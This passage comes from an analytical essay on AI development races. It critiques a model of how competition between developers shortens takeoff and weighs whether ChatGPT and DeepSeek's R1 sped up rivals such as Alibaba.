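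| A head start matters half as much | 29.4 | 69 |
| A head start matters twice as much | 14.6 | 69 |

Competition makes development about two to nine times as fast in these cases, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The method fails if takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes the developers settle on spending half of their computing power on research.

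The 51 months are the difference in Gan's model between developers competing and following a common rule, not the effect of a rival's breakthrough. OpenAI, Google and others were already competing before ChatGPT and would have continued without it. A breakthrough could at most make that competition more intense. Developers in Gan's model choose their research share once and never see how far the others have got, so the model has no equivalent of ChatGPT or R1.

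The nearest equivalent is a sudden belief that a head start matters twice as much. That shortens takeoff by 3.4 months, from 18 to 14.6, even though the developers stop serving customers and put 95% of their computing power into research. The gain is small because Gan assumes that doubling the computing power for research makes research only about 1.4 times as fast.

The model also assumes that total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. This leaves out new investment, which is the main way ChatGPT could have sped up development. So the model can neither support nor refute Habryka's estimate.

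In the model, if one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula, they then finish in about 20 months instead of 18. Restraint by one developer therefore gains some time, but very little compared with an agreement that binds everyone.

### What others learned from R1

DeepSeek's published method and alarm at R1 would affect different organizations. A published method helps researchers most when they don't already know it, including those at universities that aren't racing anyone. Alarm should affect the companies with the most to lose, whether or not the rival publishes anything.

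The leading American companies probably had the least to learn about how to train a reasoning model. OpenAI had already built o1. The day after R1 came out, Google released a reasoning model that beat o1-preview on Epoch's index, too soon to have relied on DeepSeek's paper. Anthropic released one five weeks later, so it had little time to use the paper. These companies could still learn how to train and run models more cheaply, which is what Meta set up war rooms to do.

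Developers further behind had more to gain, and the small reproduction by researchers in Hong Kong shows how quickly others could copy the basic approach. At Alibaba, one of the larger companies, the best model's Epoch score rose by 4.3 points in the four months to January 25, 2025, and by 11.4 points in the next six months. The overall record rose by only 4.8 points in those six months, so Alibaba's gap to it shrank from 9.3 points to 2.7.

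This is consistent with Alibaba learning from R1, but the same result could have come from alarm at R1 and the sharp rise in Alibaba's spending that followed. Alibaba may also have already been developing its own reasoning models. Separating these causes would require knowing which of DeepSeek's methods Alibaba adopted and when it began the work.

If learning was the main effect, R1 helped other developers catch up without moving the frontier much. A record-based index would not measure this catch-up. It may matter later, since more developers near the frontier means more competition and more people who might find the next improvement.

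Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about publishing. In his model, if every developer shared its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But he calculates shared progress from the developers' average research effort rather than their combined effort, so three developers who pool their findings advance no faster than one working alone. This rules out any gain from learning. R1 also differed from his ideal case because DeepSeek published a finished method once, while its competitors kept most of their research private and still had strong reasons to get ahead.
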